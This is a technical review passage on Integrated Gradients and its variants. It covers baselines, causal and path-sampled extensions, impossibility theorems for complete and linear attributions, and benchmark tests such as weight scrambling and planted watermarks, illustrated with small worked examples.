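The method satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry preservation and implementation invariance, but not completeness, because the attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output over the random baselines. It therefore belongs to the family that Samet and Tauman described in 1982, when they dropped the requirement that revenue equal cost. Sensitivity(a) can also fail. For example, F(x) = 4x − 3x² is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but its average over that interval is also 1, so the only feature gets an attribution of zero.

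Kamalov and colleagues want to address noise in the gradient. They prove that if the noise is independent from point to point, the weights G(t) = t cut the variance of each attribution to a third of its value under IG. They checked this by adding random noise to the gradients of three simple functions, with 1,000 trials for each. The variance fell to between 0.334 and 0.339 of its IG value.

The weights also shrink the attributions, so this is less of an improvement than it seems. For a linear model, every attribution halves. Doubling them to restore their original size multiplies the variance by four, which leaves it a third higher than under IG. The attributions shrink more when the output levels off early. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the attribution drops from 1 to 1/4, because f rises only in the first half of the path, where the weights are smallest.

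### Passing credit back to causes

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, published in October. In a cell, a protein called a transcription factor may switch on a gene. If a network uses the gene's activity but not the factor, IG credits the gene. A biologist who wants to know what started the process would be more interested in the factor.

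Causal IG needs a causal graph, which lists the features that directly influence each feature, and a fitted model that predicts each feature from its causes. It still evaluates the gradient at points on the straight line, but it assigns credit differently. It splits each feature's movement into a part predicted by its causes and a remainder, and gives the credit for the predicted part to those causes.

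Suppose that F = x₂, that both features go from 0 to 1, and that x₁ causes x₂ with a predicted value of 0.8x₁. IG gives (0, 1). Causal IG gives (0.8, 0.2), because x₁ accounts for 0.8 of the rise in x₂. Most of the credit goes to x₁ although the network never uses it, so the method breaks the dummy axiom. Michiels and colleagues intend this, describing Causal IG as faithful to the data rather than to the model. They do not recommend it for finding a network's mistakes.

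They prove completeness and implementation invariance. Linearity holds if both models are explained with the same graph and the same predictions, and symmetry preservation holds if the two features also have the same role in the graph. Sensitivity(a) holds only for the credit a feature receives directly. For example, if F = 0.8x₁ − x₂, the prediction is the same as before, and only x₁ changes, from 0 to 1, then the output rises by 0.8. Feature 1 gets 0.8 directly and −0.8 through x₂, for a total of zero, while feature 2 gets 0.8 even though it did not change.

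In the main experiment, Michiels and colleagues generated data with 100 to 1,000 features from known causal rules, so they could calculate the true effect of setting each feature to a chosen value. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by true effect. For features at the top of the causal graph, Causal IG's ranking matched almost perfectly and IG's was far off. A causal version of Shapley values came close but took hours instead of minutes. Causal IG was given the true rules, so the result shows only how well it uses causal knowledge when that knowledge is available.

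A test on real immune cells, some exposed to the signalling protein interferon-β, used a graph that was only approximate. Causal IG scored two to three times as high as IG and another common method at ranking the responsive transcription factors above other genes. IG and the other method were better at finding the genes whose activity had changed most, which are mostly effects of the response.

| Method | What determines the path or weights | Claimed fault of IG | Axioms that can fail |
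|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | input | perturbations add features | symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance, NDP |
| Guided IG | input, baseline, model | noise from steep regions | linearity, affine scale invariance |
| Geodesic IG | input, baseline, model | large attributions that cancel | linearity, symmetry preservation |
| Spectral IG | input, baseline | fine detail enters too early | symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance, NDP |
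| Path-Sampled IG | input, baseline, sampling rule | noisy gradients | completeness, Sensitivity(a) |
| Causal IG | input, baseline, causal graph | credit goes to effects, not causes | dummy, Sensitivity(a), symmetry preservation |

### What a black baseline hides

The axioms do not specify the baseline, though it can matter as much as the path. IG multiplies each average derivative by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives two examples. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the label "killer whale". A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but if the baseline is also zero, IG gives blood sugar no credit when a model correctly predicts danger for such a patient.

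These zero attributions are defensible when the baseline represents missing information. If black stands for absence, a black pixel has nothing to contribute. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) took this view when they objected to a study that had counted such pixels in its comparison of trained and untrained networks. The defence fails for blood sugar, because a value of zero would be a dangerously low measurement rather than missing information.

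Any monotone path, even a curved one, gives zero attribution to a feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input, because that feature stays constant along the path. With a black baseline, Guided IG therefore gives black pixels zero attribution, as IG does. Geodesic IG and Spectral IG can give them nonzero attribution, but only because their paths brighten those pixels between the two endpoints, where they are black.

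Sturmfels and colleagues compare several other baselines:

- The image furthest from the input, with each pixel as different as possible from its actual value. No pixel is ignored, but this baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph and so hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy. It looks uninformative to a person, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
- Random noise. Some pixels will match the noise by chance and get almost no credit.

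Blur IG's path starts at an image of nearly uniform colour, although Xu and colleagues present the method as removing the need for a baseline. It therefore has the same weakness as using a blurred copy of the input as the baseline. A photograph of a blank wall is already uniform, so blurring doesn't change it and every pixel gets an attribution of zero, whatever the network's score.

The best baseline also varies with the data. In the box test from *Guided Integrated Gradients*, IG scored 0.655 on ImageNet with a black baseline and 0.689 with the average of two random ones. On retinal scans, the black baseline scored higher, at 0.833 compared with 0.791 for random.

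### Averaging over baselines

If no single baseline will do, one can average over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, take the baselines from the data itself. Their method, expected gradients, is

Aᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂ᵢF(x′ + t(x − x′))]

where E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from the data and over values of t between 0 and 1. A missing pixel then means a pixel that could have had any of its usual values, instead of one that is black.

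The attribution to a black pixel depends on the baseline. Let F = 1 − x, so a darker pixel scores higher, and let the input be x = 0. Integrated gradients gives the pixel 0 with a black baseline (x′ = 0) and 1 with a white one (x′ = 1). If half the pixels in the data are black and half are white, expected gradients gives it 1/2.

Averaging integrated gradients over a set of baselines keeps linearity and dummy because the baselines don't depend on the model. Completeness changes so that the attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Symmetry preservation also needs rewording, since the original axiom assumes one baseline value per feature. For F = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), if feature 1 averages 0 in the data and feature 2 averages 1, the attributions are (1, 0). These attributions are reasonable if one wants to know what is unusual about this input.

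Sturmfels and colleagues found that, for the same number of gradient calculations, expected gradients was further from its exact value than IG was from its own. Averaging also replaces the choice of a single baseline with the choice of which data to average over. A patient's attributions will differ depending on whether the baselines are healthy people or other patients, and no axiom on any of the lists determines which group to use. Sturmfels and colleagues tested the different baselines on 1,000 photographs by removing the pixels with the largest attributions, but did not conclude which was best.

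### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and made a second network that differed only in its first layer, which they adjusted to cancel the shift exactly. The two networks give the same output for each digit. They argue that the explanations should be the same too, a requirement they call *input invariance*.

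With a baseline of zeros, IG fails this test because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so IG compares the digit with a different image in each. For F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), IG with a baseline of zeros gives (1/2, 1/2). After subtracting 1 from both features, the same model is (u₁ + 1)(u₂ + 1) and the input is (0, 0). The input now equals the baseline, so both attributions are zero.

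If the baseline shifts with the input, to (−1, −1), the attributions are (1/2, 1/2) again. This holds for any such shift, because IG depends on the baseline only through the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ and the model's gradients along the line, and the shift changes neither. This property is a special case of affine scale invariance. In an experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, a baseline defined as the darkest pixel value in the data moved with the encoding, and IG gave identical results for both networks.

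They then showed that this fix fails when the shift varies from pixel to pixel. They added a faint hand-drawn cat to every digit and adjusted the network to cancel it. IG's explanation then showed the cat, both with a baseline of zeros and with a uniformly black one. The earlier reply still applies. In the new encoding, a black image with the cat added represents black, and using it as the baseline removes the cat from the explanation.

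The objection shows that "use a baseline of zeros" is not a well-defined instruction until someone says what zero means, but it does not show that IG is inconsistent. Kindermans and colleagues worry that a bad choice might go unnoticed in an audio or language model, whereas a cat in an explanation of a digit is obvious. Expected gradients handles constant shifts automatically because its baselines come from the same data as the input, so any such shift, including the cat, moves them all by the same amount.

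## Proofs that complete and linear attributions can mislead, 2019 to 2026

A user who has chosen a path and a baseline can still draw the wrong conclusion from an attribution. Suppose two models, f and g, each have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first is f(x) = x. The second rises with slope 2 from g(0) = 0 to g(0.75) = 1.5, then falls with slope 2, so that g(1) = 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so by completeness the feature gets an attribution of 1 in both models. But raising the feature to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.8.

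Suppose the output is a credit score and the feature measures savings. An applicant who saves more because the attribution is 1 will raise their score under f and lower it under g. Choosing a different path would not help, because completeness alone determines the attribution when there is only one feature. A feature can also have a large attribution but no effect near the input, or a zero attribution but a strong effect there.

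| Model between 0 and 1 | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| f: slope 1 throughout | 1 | 1 |
| g: slope 2 up to 0.75, then −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Slope 4/3 up to 0.75, then flat | 1 | 0 |
| Slope −2/3 up to 0.75, then 2 | 0 | 2 |

### The user's question as a hypothesis test

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general theorem of this kind for methods that are complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. SHAP is a popular relative of the Shapley–Shubik method and replaces missing features with values drawn from data. An earlier version of the paper (2022) lists some uses of attributions: describing how a model behaves near an input, spotting features it should not be using, and advising people how to change a decision.

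The theorem treats the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attributions A(F) but not the model F, and has to decide between two hypotheses. For example, H₀ might be that a small increase in feature i raises the output, and H₁ that it lowers the output. A test is a rule h that turns the attributions into a probability of answering H₁. Its quality depends on two numbers:

specificity = the smallest value of 1 − h(A(F)) over all models F in H₀

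sensitivity = the smallest value of h(A(F)) over all models F in H₁

Both are worst cases: they measure how often the user answers correctly when the model is the least favourable one in the class. (If there is no smallest value, the greatest lower bound takes its place.) A perfect test scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attributions and answers H₁ with probability p has specificity 1 − p and sensitivity p, which add up to 1. The theorem is that, for a rich enough class of models, every test based on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

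specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so in the worst case no way of reading the attributions beats guessing.

The proof extends the example of f and g to many features:

1. Take an additive model F = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Each feature gets exactly the change in its own term, fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ).
2. Near the input, replace fᵢ by a function that has the same value at xᵢ but moves in the opposite direction.
3. Further away, bend the new function so that it returns to the old value at the baseline. If the method averages over many baselines, bend it so that the average output stays the same.
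4. The two models now have identical attributions, so any test answers H₁ with the same probability p for both. One model belongs to H₀ and the other to H₁, so specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity is at most p.

The richness condition ensures that the class contains the bent models. Piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can compute, are enough. The baseline must also lie outside the region that the question concerns. Otherwise the attribution can answer the question. For example, if the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, a one-feature attribution shows exactly whether the output is higher at 1 than at 0.

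"Linear" has to mean slightly more here than the axiom of that name. Consider a method for two features that gives

A₁ = ∂₁F(x) and A₂ = F(x) − F(x′) − ∂₁F(x)

This method is complete and linear in F, yet its first entry is the slope at the input, so a user can read off the local effect of feature 1 without error. It breaks the dummy axiom. For F = x₁, when x₁ changes from 0 to 2, it attributes 1 to each feature, although the model ignores feature 2. Step 1 requires a method to explain an additive model one feature at a time, which follows from completeness, linearity and dummy together. IG and SHAP satisfy all three.

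For an additive model, the axioms allow only one attribution, which depends only on each term's values at the baseline and the input. As a result, f and g receive the same attributions, and this remains true even if the axioms are made strict enough that only IG satisfies them.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

A single pair of counterexample models is enough to prove the bound, even if such models are rare in practice. A user who knows something about the model being explained can rule out some of these counterexamples.

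Suppose the user knows that the slope of a one-feature model never exceeds L in size, and sees an attribution of A between baseline 0 and input 1. How long could the output have been falling at full speed before the input? If it falls with slope −L over a final stretch of length δ, it must have risen by A + Lδ over the rest, so

A + Lδ ≤ L(1 − δ), which gives δ ≤ (L − A)/(2L)

For L = 2 and A = 1 the limit is 1/4, so g is the most extreme case. For L = 1.1 the limit is about 0.045, so an attribution of 1 means the output rose over nearly the whole interval. But the slope at the input could be anything between −1.1 and 1.1.

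To learn about that slope, the user also needs a limit on how fast slopes change. If the gradient of an n-feature model changes by at most β per unit of distance, then IG satisfies

|∂ᵢF(x) − IGᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)| ≤ β·‖x − x′‖/2

for every feature that changes, where ‖x − x′‖ is the length of the straight line. The reason is that IGᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is the average slope along the line, and the slope a distance s from the input differs from the slope at the input by at most βs. With one feature, a line of length 1 and β = 1, an attribution of 1 puts the slope at the input between 1/2 and 3/2.

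This guarantee is usually weak for images. The line from an all-black to an all-white image of 100 × 100 pixels has length 100, so β would have to be very small for the bound to be informative. ReLU networks have kinks, so there may be no β for them.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result about attributions that have the wrong sign. A simple calculation shows that wrong signs can occur without specially built models. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into an odd number of equal pieces, and a coin toss sets the slope on each piece to 1 or −1. The attribution is the average slope. With three pieces, its sign disagrees with the slope at the input 25% of the time. With 101 pieces, it disagrees 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Trained networks do not get their slopes from coin tosses, so how often this happens in them is an empirical question.

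### Experiments and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on trained models, using eight datasets. They plotted ROC curves, which show sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for counting an attribution as a "yes" varies. In some tests IG and SHAP did little better than random guessing, which gives a diagonal line. This matters for the worst-case objection, because the experimenters did not build the networks to defeat the attributions.

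They recommend defining the task first and then testing it directly by evaluating the model repeatedly. They report that this can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. For f and g, it is enough to compare the outputs at 1 and 1.1.

Answering questions about a range of changes takes more evaluations. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1 and the user wants its average after a random change to one feature. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 185 random evaluations give an estimate within 0.1 of the true average with at least 95% probability. An ordinary IG calculation uses roughly as many steps, but it covers all the features at once.

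Direct queries also need assumptions. No finite number of evaluations can show that a feature has no effect within a range, because the output could have a narrow spike between two of them. If the slope is known to be at most 2, evaluations 0.01 apart determine the output between them to within 0.01.

Some people also can't follow the advice. An applicant who receives a decision and some attributions has no model to query, and a developer who scans attributions for anything odd does not yet have a question to test. The theorem is less damaging for the developer, since a strange attribution can suggest an experiment even if it proves nothing.

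### Local and overall importance

Before the PNAS article, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) had proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that completeness conflicts with a different requirement, which they call *weak dependence* on the input. Their theorem concerns piecewise linear models, such as ReLU networks. Within one linear piece, changing a feature by one unit has the same effect everywhere, so weak dependence requires the attributions to be the same everywhere in that piece too. Plain gradients satisfy this requirement.

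Completeness as the 2017 paper defines it conflicts directly with weak dependence. For f(x) = x and a baseline of zero, completeness requires an attribution of 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2, but weak dependence requires the same attribution at both points. Srinivas and Fleuret use a much looser version of completeness, which requires only that some fixed formula give F(x) − F(x′) from the input, the baseline and the attributions at both.

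In general, a linear piece cannot be recovered from its attribution. A linear piece in n features has n + 1 parameters (n slopes and a constant), while an attribution has only n entries. If the attribution varies continuously with the parameters, two different linear pieces must therefore share the same attribution, and no formula can recover both. Without continuity, a contrived method could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, but no practical method does this.

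Srinivas and Fleuret point out two exceptions. The first occurs when the input and the baseline lie on the same linear piece. The second is a ReLU network without constant terms, for which F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ·∂ᵢF(x), so the output can be computed from the gradient and the input.

They show what goes wrong with IG using a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and zero otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0).

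| Input | IG, feature 1 | IG, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie on the same linear piece, where the output is three times as sensitive to feature 1 as to feature 2. Yet IG ranks feature 2 first at one input, ranks the two features equally at another, and ranks feature 1 first at the third.

This function has jumps, which no ReLU network can compute, but the problem does not depend on them. The continuous function

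F = x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1)

agrees with theirs whenever both features are at most 1 or both are above 1, and IG gives the numbers in the table for it as well. Since F is additive, so does every other method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy.

These attributions, which Srinivas and Fleuret call counter-intuitive, correctly measure how much each feature contributes to the change in output. The output rises by 6 between (0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), and feature 2 accounts for 3.5 of that because it has the steeper slope for the first two thirds of the path. Srinivas and Fleuret distinguish local importance, which is the output's sensitivity to a feature, from global importance, which is the feature's contribution to the output. They prove that one list of n numbers cannot express both, but they do not prove that either is the wrong thing to want.

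Sarpong and Commey make a related distinction between dividing a single prediction among its features and asking how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. They warn that confusing the two is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings, and that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Those assumptions are needed for interventions in the world, where changing one feature may change others, but anyone with access to the model can change one input and hold the rest fixed without them. This kind of change distinguishes f from g.

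Srinivas and Fleuret's own solution is to use a longer list. Their full-gradient representation also gives credit to the constants inside a ReLU network, called biases:

F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ·∂F/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ·∂F/∂bₖ

where b₁, b₂, … are the biases. Together these terms add up to the output, and the slopes and the bias terms stay constant within each linear piece. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, all the credit goes to the first constant 1 and none to the feature, whereas IG with a zero baseline gives the feature 1. The price is that a large network has a great many biases, and few users want a score for each of them. When Srinivas and Fleuret compress the list into a single picture for display, they lose the guarantee again, as their theorem requires.

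### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an explanation as a simple model that approximates the complicated one near the input. A user chooses a class of simple models, an error measure and a *neighbourhood*, which is a probability distribution over altered inputs. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest average error. They show that eight popular methods, including IG, fit this description with different choices.

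For IG with a zero baseline, the altered inputs are scaled-down copies tx of the input, with t spread evenly between 0 and 1. The simple model is linear in the scaling factors of the features, and the error is the squared difference between its slopes and those of F. This error is smallest when each slope of the model equals the average of the corresponding slope of F, which gives the IG formula. All features in a copy must have the same scaling factor. With independent factors, F = x₁x₂² at (1, 1) would give attributions of (1/3, 1/2), which do not add up to F(1, 1) = 1.

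In these terms, an attribution of 1 fits f perfectly but fits g badly. The slope of g is 2 for three quarters of the line and −2 for the rest, so the average squared error is ¾·1² + ¼·3² = 3, compared with 0 for f. Publishing this error next to the attribution would warn the user about g, but it would not show whether g is rising or falling at the input. A model that has slope −2 up to x = 0.25 and slope 2 after that also has an attribution of 1 and an error of 3, but it is rising at the input.

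Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let G be the class of simple models, and let d(F, G) be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any model in G can achieve in approximating F. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(F, G). They prove this by taking the line segment from x to the input where the explanation's error is largest as the new neighbourhood.

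A small example is F = x² between 0 and 1, with the input at 1 and straight lines as the simple models.

| Straight line | Largest error from 0.9 to 1 | Largest error from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent at the input, 2x − 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Line with the slope that IG gives, x | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Best line for the whole interval, x − 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Here d(F, G) is 0.125. The tangent is an excellent approximation near the input and a poor one further away, while the IG line is mediocre in both places.

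The theorem assumes almost nothing about the model or the data, so its conclusion is weak. The second neighbourhood may stretch across the whole input space, and if F is nearly linear, d(F, G) is tiny and the theorem restricts very little. The theorem also matters only to someone who accepts that explanations are approximations. Someone dividing up a total, as in cost sharing, has no reason to care how well a linear approximation fits.

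The same disagreement appears in Han and colleagues' advice to use methods that exactly recover any model that is itself simple. For F = 3x at x = 2, the gradient is 3, which is the coefficient. IG with a zero baseline gives 6, so it fails their criterion, and they suggest dropping the multiplication by the input. That would give 3 and break completeness, which requires 6.

They illustrated the theorem with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. For 100 test points, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, IG, LIME and SHAP were among the methods that did best. When they added random noise instead, the best methods were plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

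### Extensions from 2023 to 2026

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (latest version 30 November 2026) that giving up completeness is not enough to escape these results. They consider a user who knows that the model belongs to some class of models and knows its prediction at one input. An explanation is *informative* if, with probability above zero, it lets the user rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. This is a very low bar, since ruling out a little behaviour in a tiny region around the input is enough.

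| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, all polynomials, smooth functions with limited slopes | functions whose slopes are limited and also change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |

The gradient also fails on the rich classes, although it is not complete. The proof changes the model in a small region around the input, which can produce any gradient there without changing the model's outputs at the sampled points. The proof for SHAP uses the fact that its values depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. A deep enough tree can fit all the sampled points with tiny regions that avoid such inputs.

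Similar reasoning works for IG. With two or more features, a random sample from a continuous distribution almost surely misses the straight line from the baseline to the input. One can therefore alter a differentiable model only inside a thin tube around that line, including its output at the baseline, to give any attributions to the features that differ between the baseline and the input. The model's predictions on the sample stay the same.

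Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations are useful at every input only if the model is already simple. They suggest supplementing explanations with other information, such as how stable the model is, and the bound involving β above shows how that could help with IG. They accept that the problem may not be serious when people use explanations to explore data or debug code, but it is more serious when a court or a patient relies on one. Their positive results guarantee little, because an explanation can be informative in their weak sense without answering the user's question.

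*Feature Attribution from First Principles* also faults the axioms. It argues that completeness and dummy are too restrictive, and keeps only linearity. It starts with functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, assigns attributions to those, and builds other models from them. One version gives feature 1 the average of F over all values of the other features, with x₁ held at its actual value. A model with a single feature has nothing to average over, so the attribution is F(x), which is 1 for both f and g. Even without those two axioms, then, this attribution doesn't distinguish the two models.

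*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. The product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) illustrates this. With a zero baseline, IG gives each feature 1/3, but setting any one of them to zero lowers the output by 1. A single score of 1 for the group describes this better, provided the user knows which features to group. In a later comparison, the same researchers object that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes complex functions with many linear pieces and offers only negative results. However, the function g has just two pieces, so the complexity is not essential.

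*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is about rankings of features across several models. It relies on the Rashomon property, which is that equally good models can use the features differently. Suppose a person's height in centimetres and in inches are both features, with small measurement errors. One training run may produce a network that relies on the first, and another run an equally accurate network that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each network must put a different feature first each time, so it can't be stable across runs unless it leaves the two unordered. The paper gives a four-line proof, checked in the proof language Lean along with some 300 related theorems. The result is a reason not to read a ranking as a fact about people's heights or about the data. It isn't a problem for explaining one particular network, because the two networks compute different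 functions and ought to have different attributions.

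## Tests against known answers and the dispute over axioms, 2018 to 2026

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the worst case. An experiment can show how IG does on an ordinary network, but only if the experimenter knows the right attribution. Natural data don't include it, so researchers have had to create tests with known answers. Some destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether the explanation changed. Others planted a feature that the network had to use, or specified the process that generated the data.

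### Scrambling a trained network

A map of what a trained network has learned ought to change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that the maps often remain visually and numerically similar.

For the numerical comparison, they ranked the pixels by the absolute value of their attributions and computed the Spearman rank correlation. This is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correlation for IG stayed near 1 while they scrambled the network layer by layer, starting from the output.

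Two of IG's inventors replied within months. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, traced the result to two choices in the analysis. The first was to count black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and so was the baseline, so IG gives those pixels zero for any network whatever. Shared zeros push the correlation up. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining values are positive and unrelated, the correlation for a large image is

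3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

which is 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8. Two networks with nothing in common would look almost identical by this measure.

The second choice was to drop the signs. When Sundararajan and Taly kept them, the correlation, averaged over 50 images, fell to zero. When they dropped the signs but left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. The remaining similarity comes from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the IG formula, since this factor is the same for both networks. They also multiplied digits by random numbers instead of gradients and got a correlation of 0.424.

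A linear model with two pixels shows the effect. Let the input be (9, 1) and the baseline zero. Trained weights of (0.5, 0.8) give attributions of (4.5, 0.8), and random weights of (−0.6, 0.3) give (−5.4, 0.3). Plotted in absolute value, both maps have a bright first pixel and a dim second one, even though the first pixel raises the output under the trained weights and lowers it under the random ones.

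Sundararajan and Taly also noticed that the sum of the attributions shrank towards zero as they scrambled the network. Completeness requires this, because the score for the original label had collapsed. But software usually rescales each map to full brightness before displaying it, which hides the change. In their reply, they argued only that the experiment had not shown IG to be untrustworthy.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) then took up these concerns in a larger study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They scrambled the Inception image network in 17 stages and measured how similar the attributions remained to the originals, with and without signs. For IG, the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. But the unsigned correlation stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several stages.

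They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 3. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels and did no better than chance on new images. IG's maps changed, mostly in sign, but the digit was still visible, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. They judged that plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which works from a network's last convolutional layer. They also judged that guided back-propagation failed and that IG neither clearly passed nor clearly failed.

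The two groups disagree less than it first appears, because IG's numbers change with the network, while the pictures people usually make from them change much less. The outline of the bird comes from the axioms. For a linear model, completeness, linearity and dummy together require the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so Shapley–Shubik and every path method would leave the same outline. (Adebayo and colleagues print half this value for IG because of an error in the integral.) Plain gradients avoid the outline but violate Sensitivity(a).

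Passing the test is weak evidence, because a method that used the weights to seed a random number generator and gave each pixel one of the resulting numbers would also pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats the test as necessary but not sufficient, and still finds IG's maps "not so convincing". *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), however, reran the test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, as IG does, was sensitive to scrambling. The test remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to its own image classifier, whose maps changed a great deal.

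### Planting a feature

In a more demanding test, the experimenter chooses something for the network to depend on. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset and models for which the relative importance of certain features should be known in advance, and found that some methods overstated the importance of unimportant features.

It is hard to make sure that the network uses the planted feature. If every dog stands on grass and every bird is in the sky, a network can classify images by the animal, the background or both. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raised this problem with Yang's benchmark and a similar one with dogs and birds. On the dog and bird dataset, they trained a network that did well with the animal alone, the background alone and both together, so there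 was no single right answer to check attributions against.

To fix this, they took photographs of two easily confused bird species and reassigned each label by coin toss, so the bird itself no longer predicted the label. They then altered only the images with one of the two new labels, for example by adding a watermark. A network that doesn't use the watermark would average 50% accuracy. With 200 test images, its chance of reaching 95% is below 10⁻⁴³, so any network that reaches it must be using the watermark.

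Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, dimming, colour shifts and random noise. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For those, they computed the share of the total absolute attribution that fell in the region where an alteration could appear. This share should be close to 100%. For a map of random numbers, it would be about the same as the fraction of the image that the region covers.

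None of the five methods consistently came close. SHAP did best, putting 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. It did well on watermarks but much less well on other alterations. Most methods also failed to shift attribution towards the planted region as training made the network depend more on it. Methods often found a watermark when it was present but missed the region when the watermark's absence decided the answer.

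The five methods did not include IG. The most similar was a version of SHAP that computes expected gradients, the average of IG over many baselines. The result gives some indication of how IG would perform, but a different choice of baseline could make it better or worse.

A low score may also arise because the test establishes what the network relies on for images like those in the dataset, while an attribution depends on the function at other inputs too. Let w be 1 if the watermark is present and 0 if not, and let u and v be two other pixels. Both models in the table equal w on every image that can occur in their data, so the planted answer for the input (1, 1, 1), with a zero baseline, is (1, 0, 0).

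| Model | What the data look like | IG | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| w + 10u(1 − u)v | u and v are always 0 or 1 | (1, −5/3, 5/3) | (1, 0, 0) |
| w + 4u(u − v)² | u and v are always equal | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 2, −2) |

IG scores 23% on the first model and 100% on the second, while Shapley–Shubik scores 100% on the first and 20% on the second. Both methods correctly apply their own definitions, and the low scores come from the inputs they evaluate. The first model responds to u and v when u is grey, and IG's straight-line path passes through grey. The second responds when u and v differ, which happens when Shapley–Shubik changes one pixel at a time.

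Any method that satisfies the dummy axiom would score perfectly on a network that truly ignored everything but the watermark. So a poor score may mean that the network behaves oddly away from the data, not that the method is bad. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because of this same difficulty in separating the effects of the network, the method and unnatural inputs.

Fully artificial tests can resolve this problem because the experimenter controls everything. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses such tests. It acknowledges that its settings look primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them, but defends them as a laboratory for examining a method before anyone deploys it.

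Zhou and colleagues also kept each label with probability r between 0.5 and 1, so that both the bird and the watermark carried information. No experiment determines the right division of credit when a network can use either, so they took one from the Shapley value. For a perfect classifier, it gives the watermark at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or at least 70% if r = 0.8. Most of the maps did not follow this pattern. But the Shapley value itself rests on axioms, so the result can't help decide whether to accept them.

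I would take Zhou and colleagues' practical advice more seriously than their league table.

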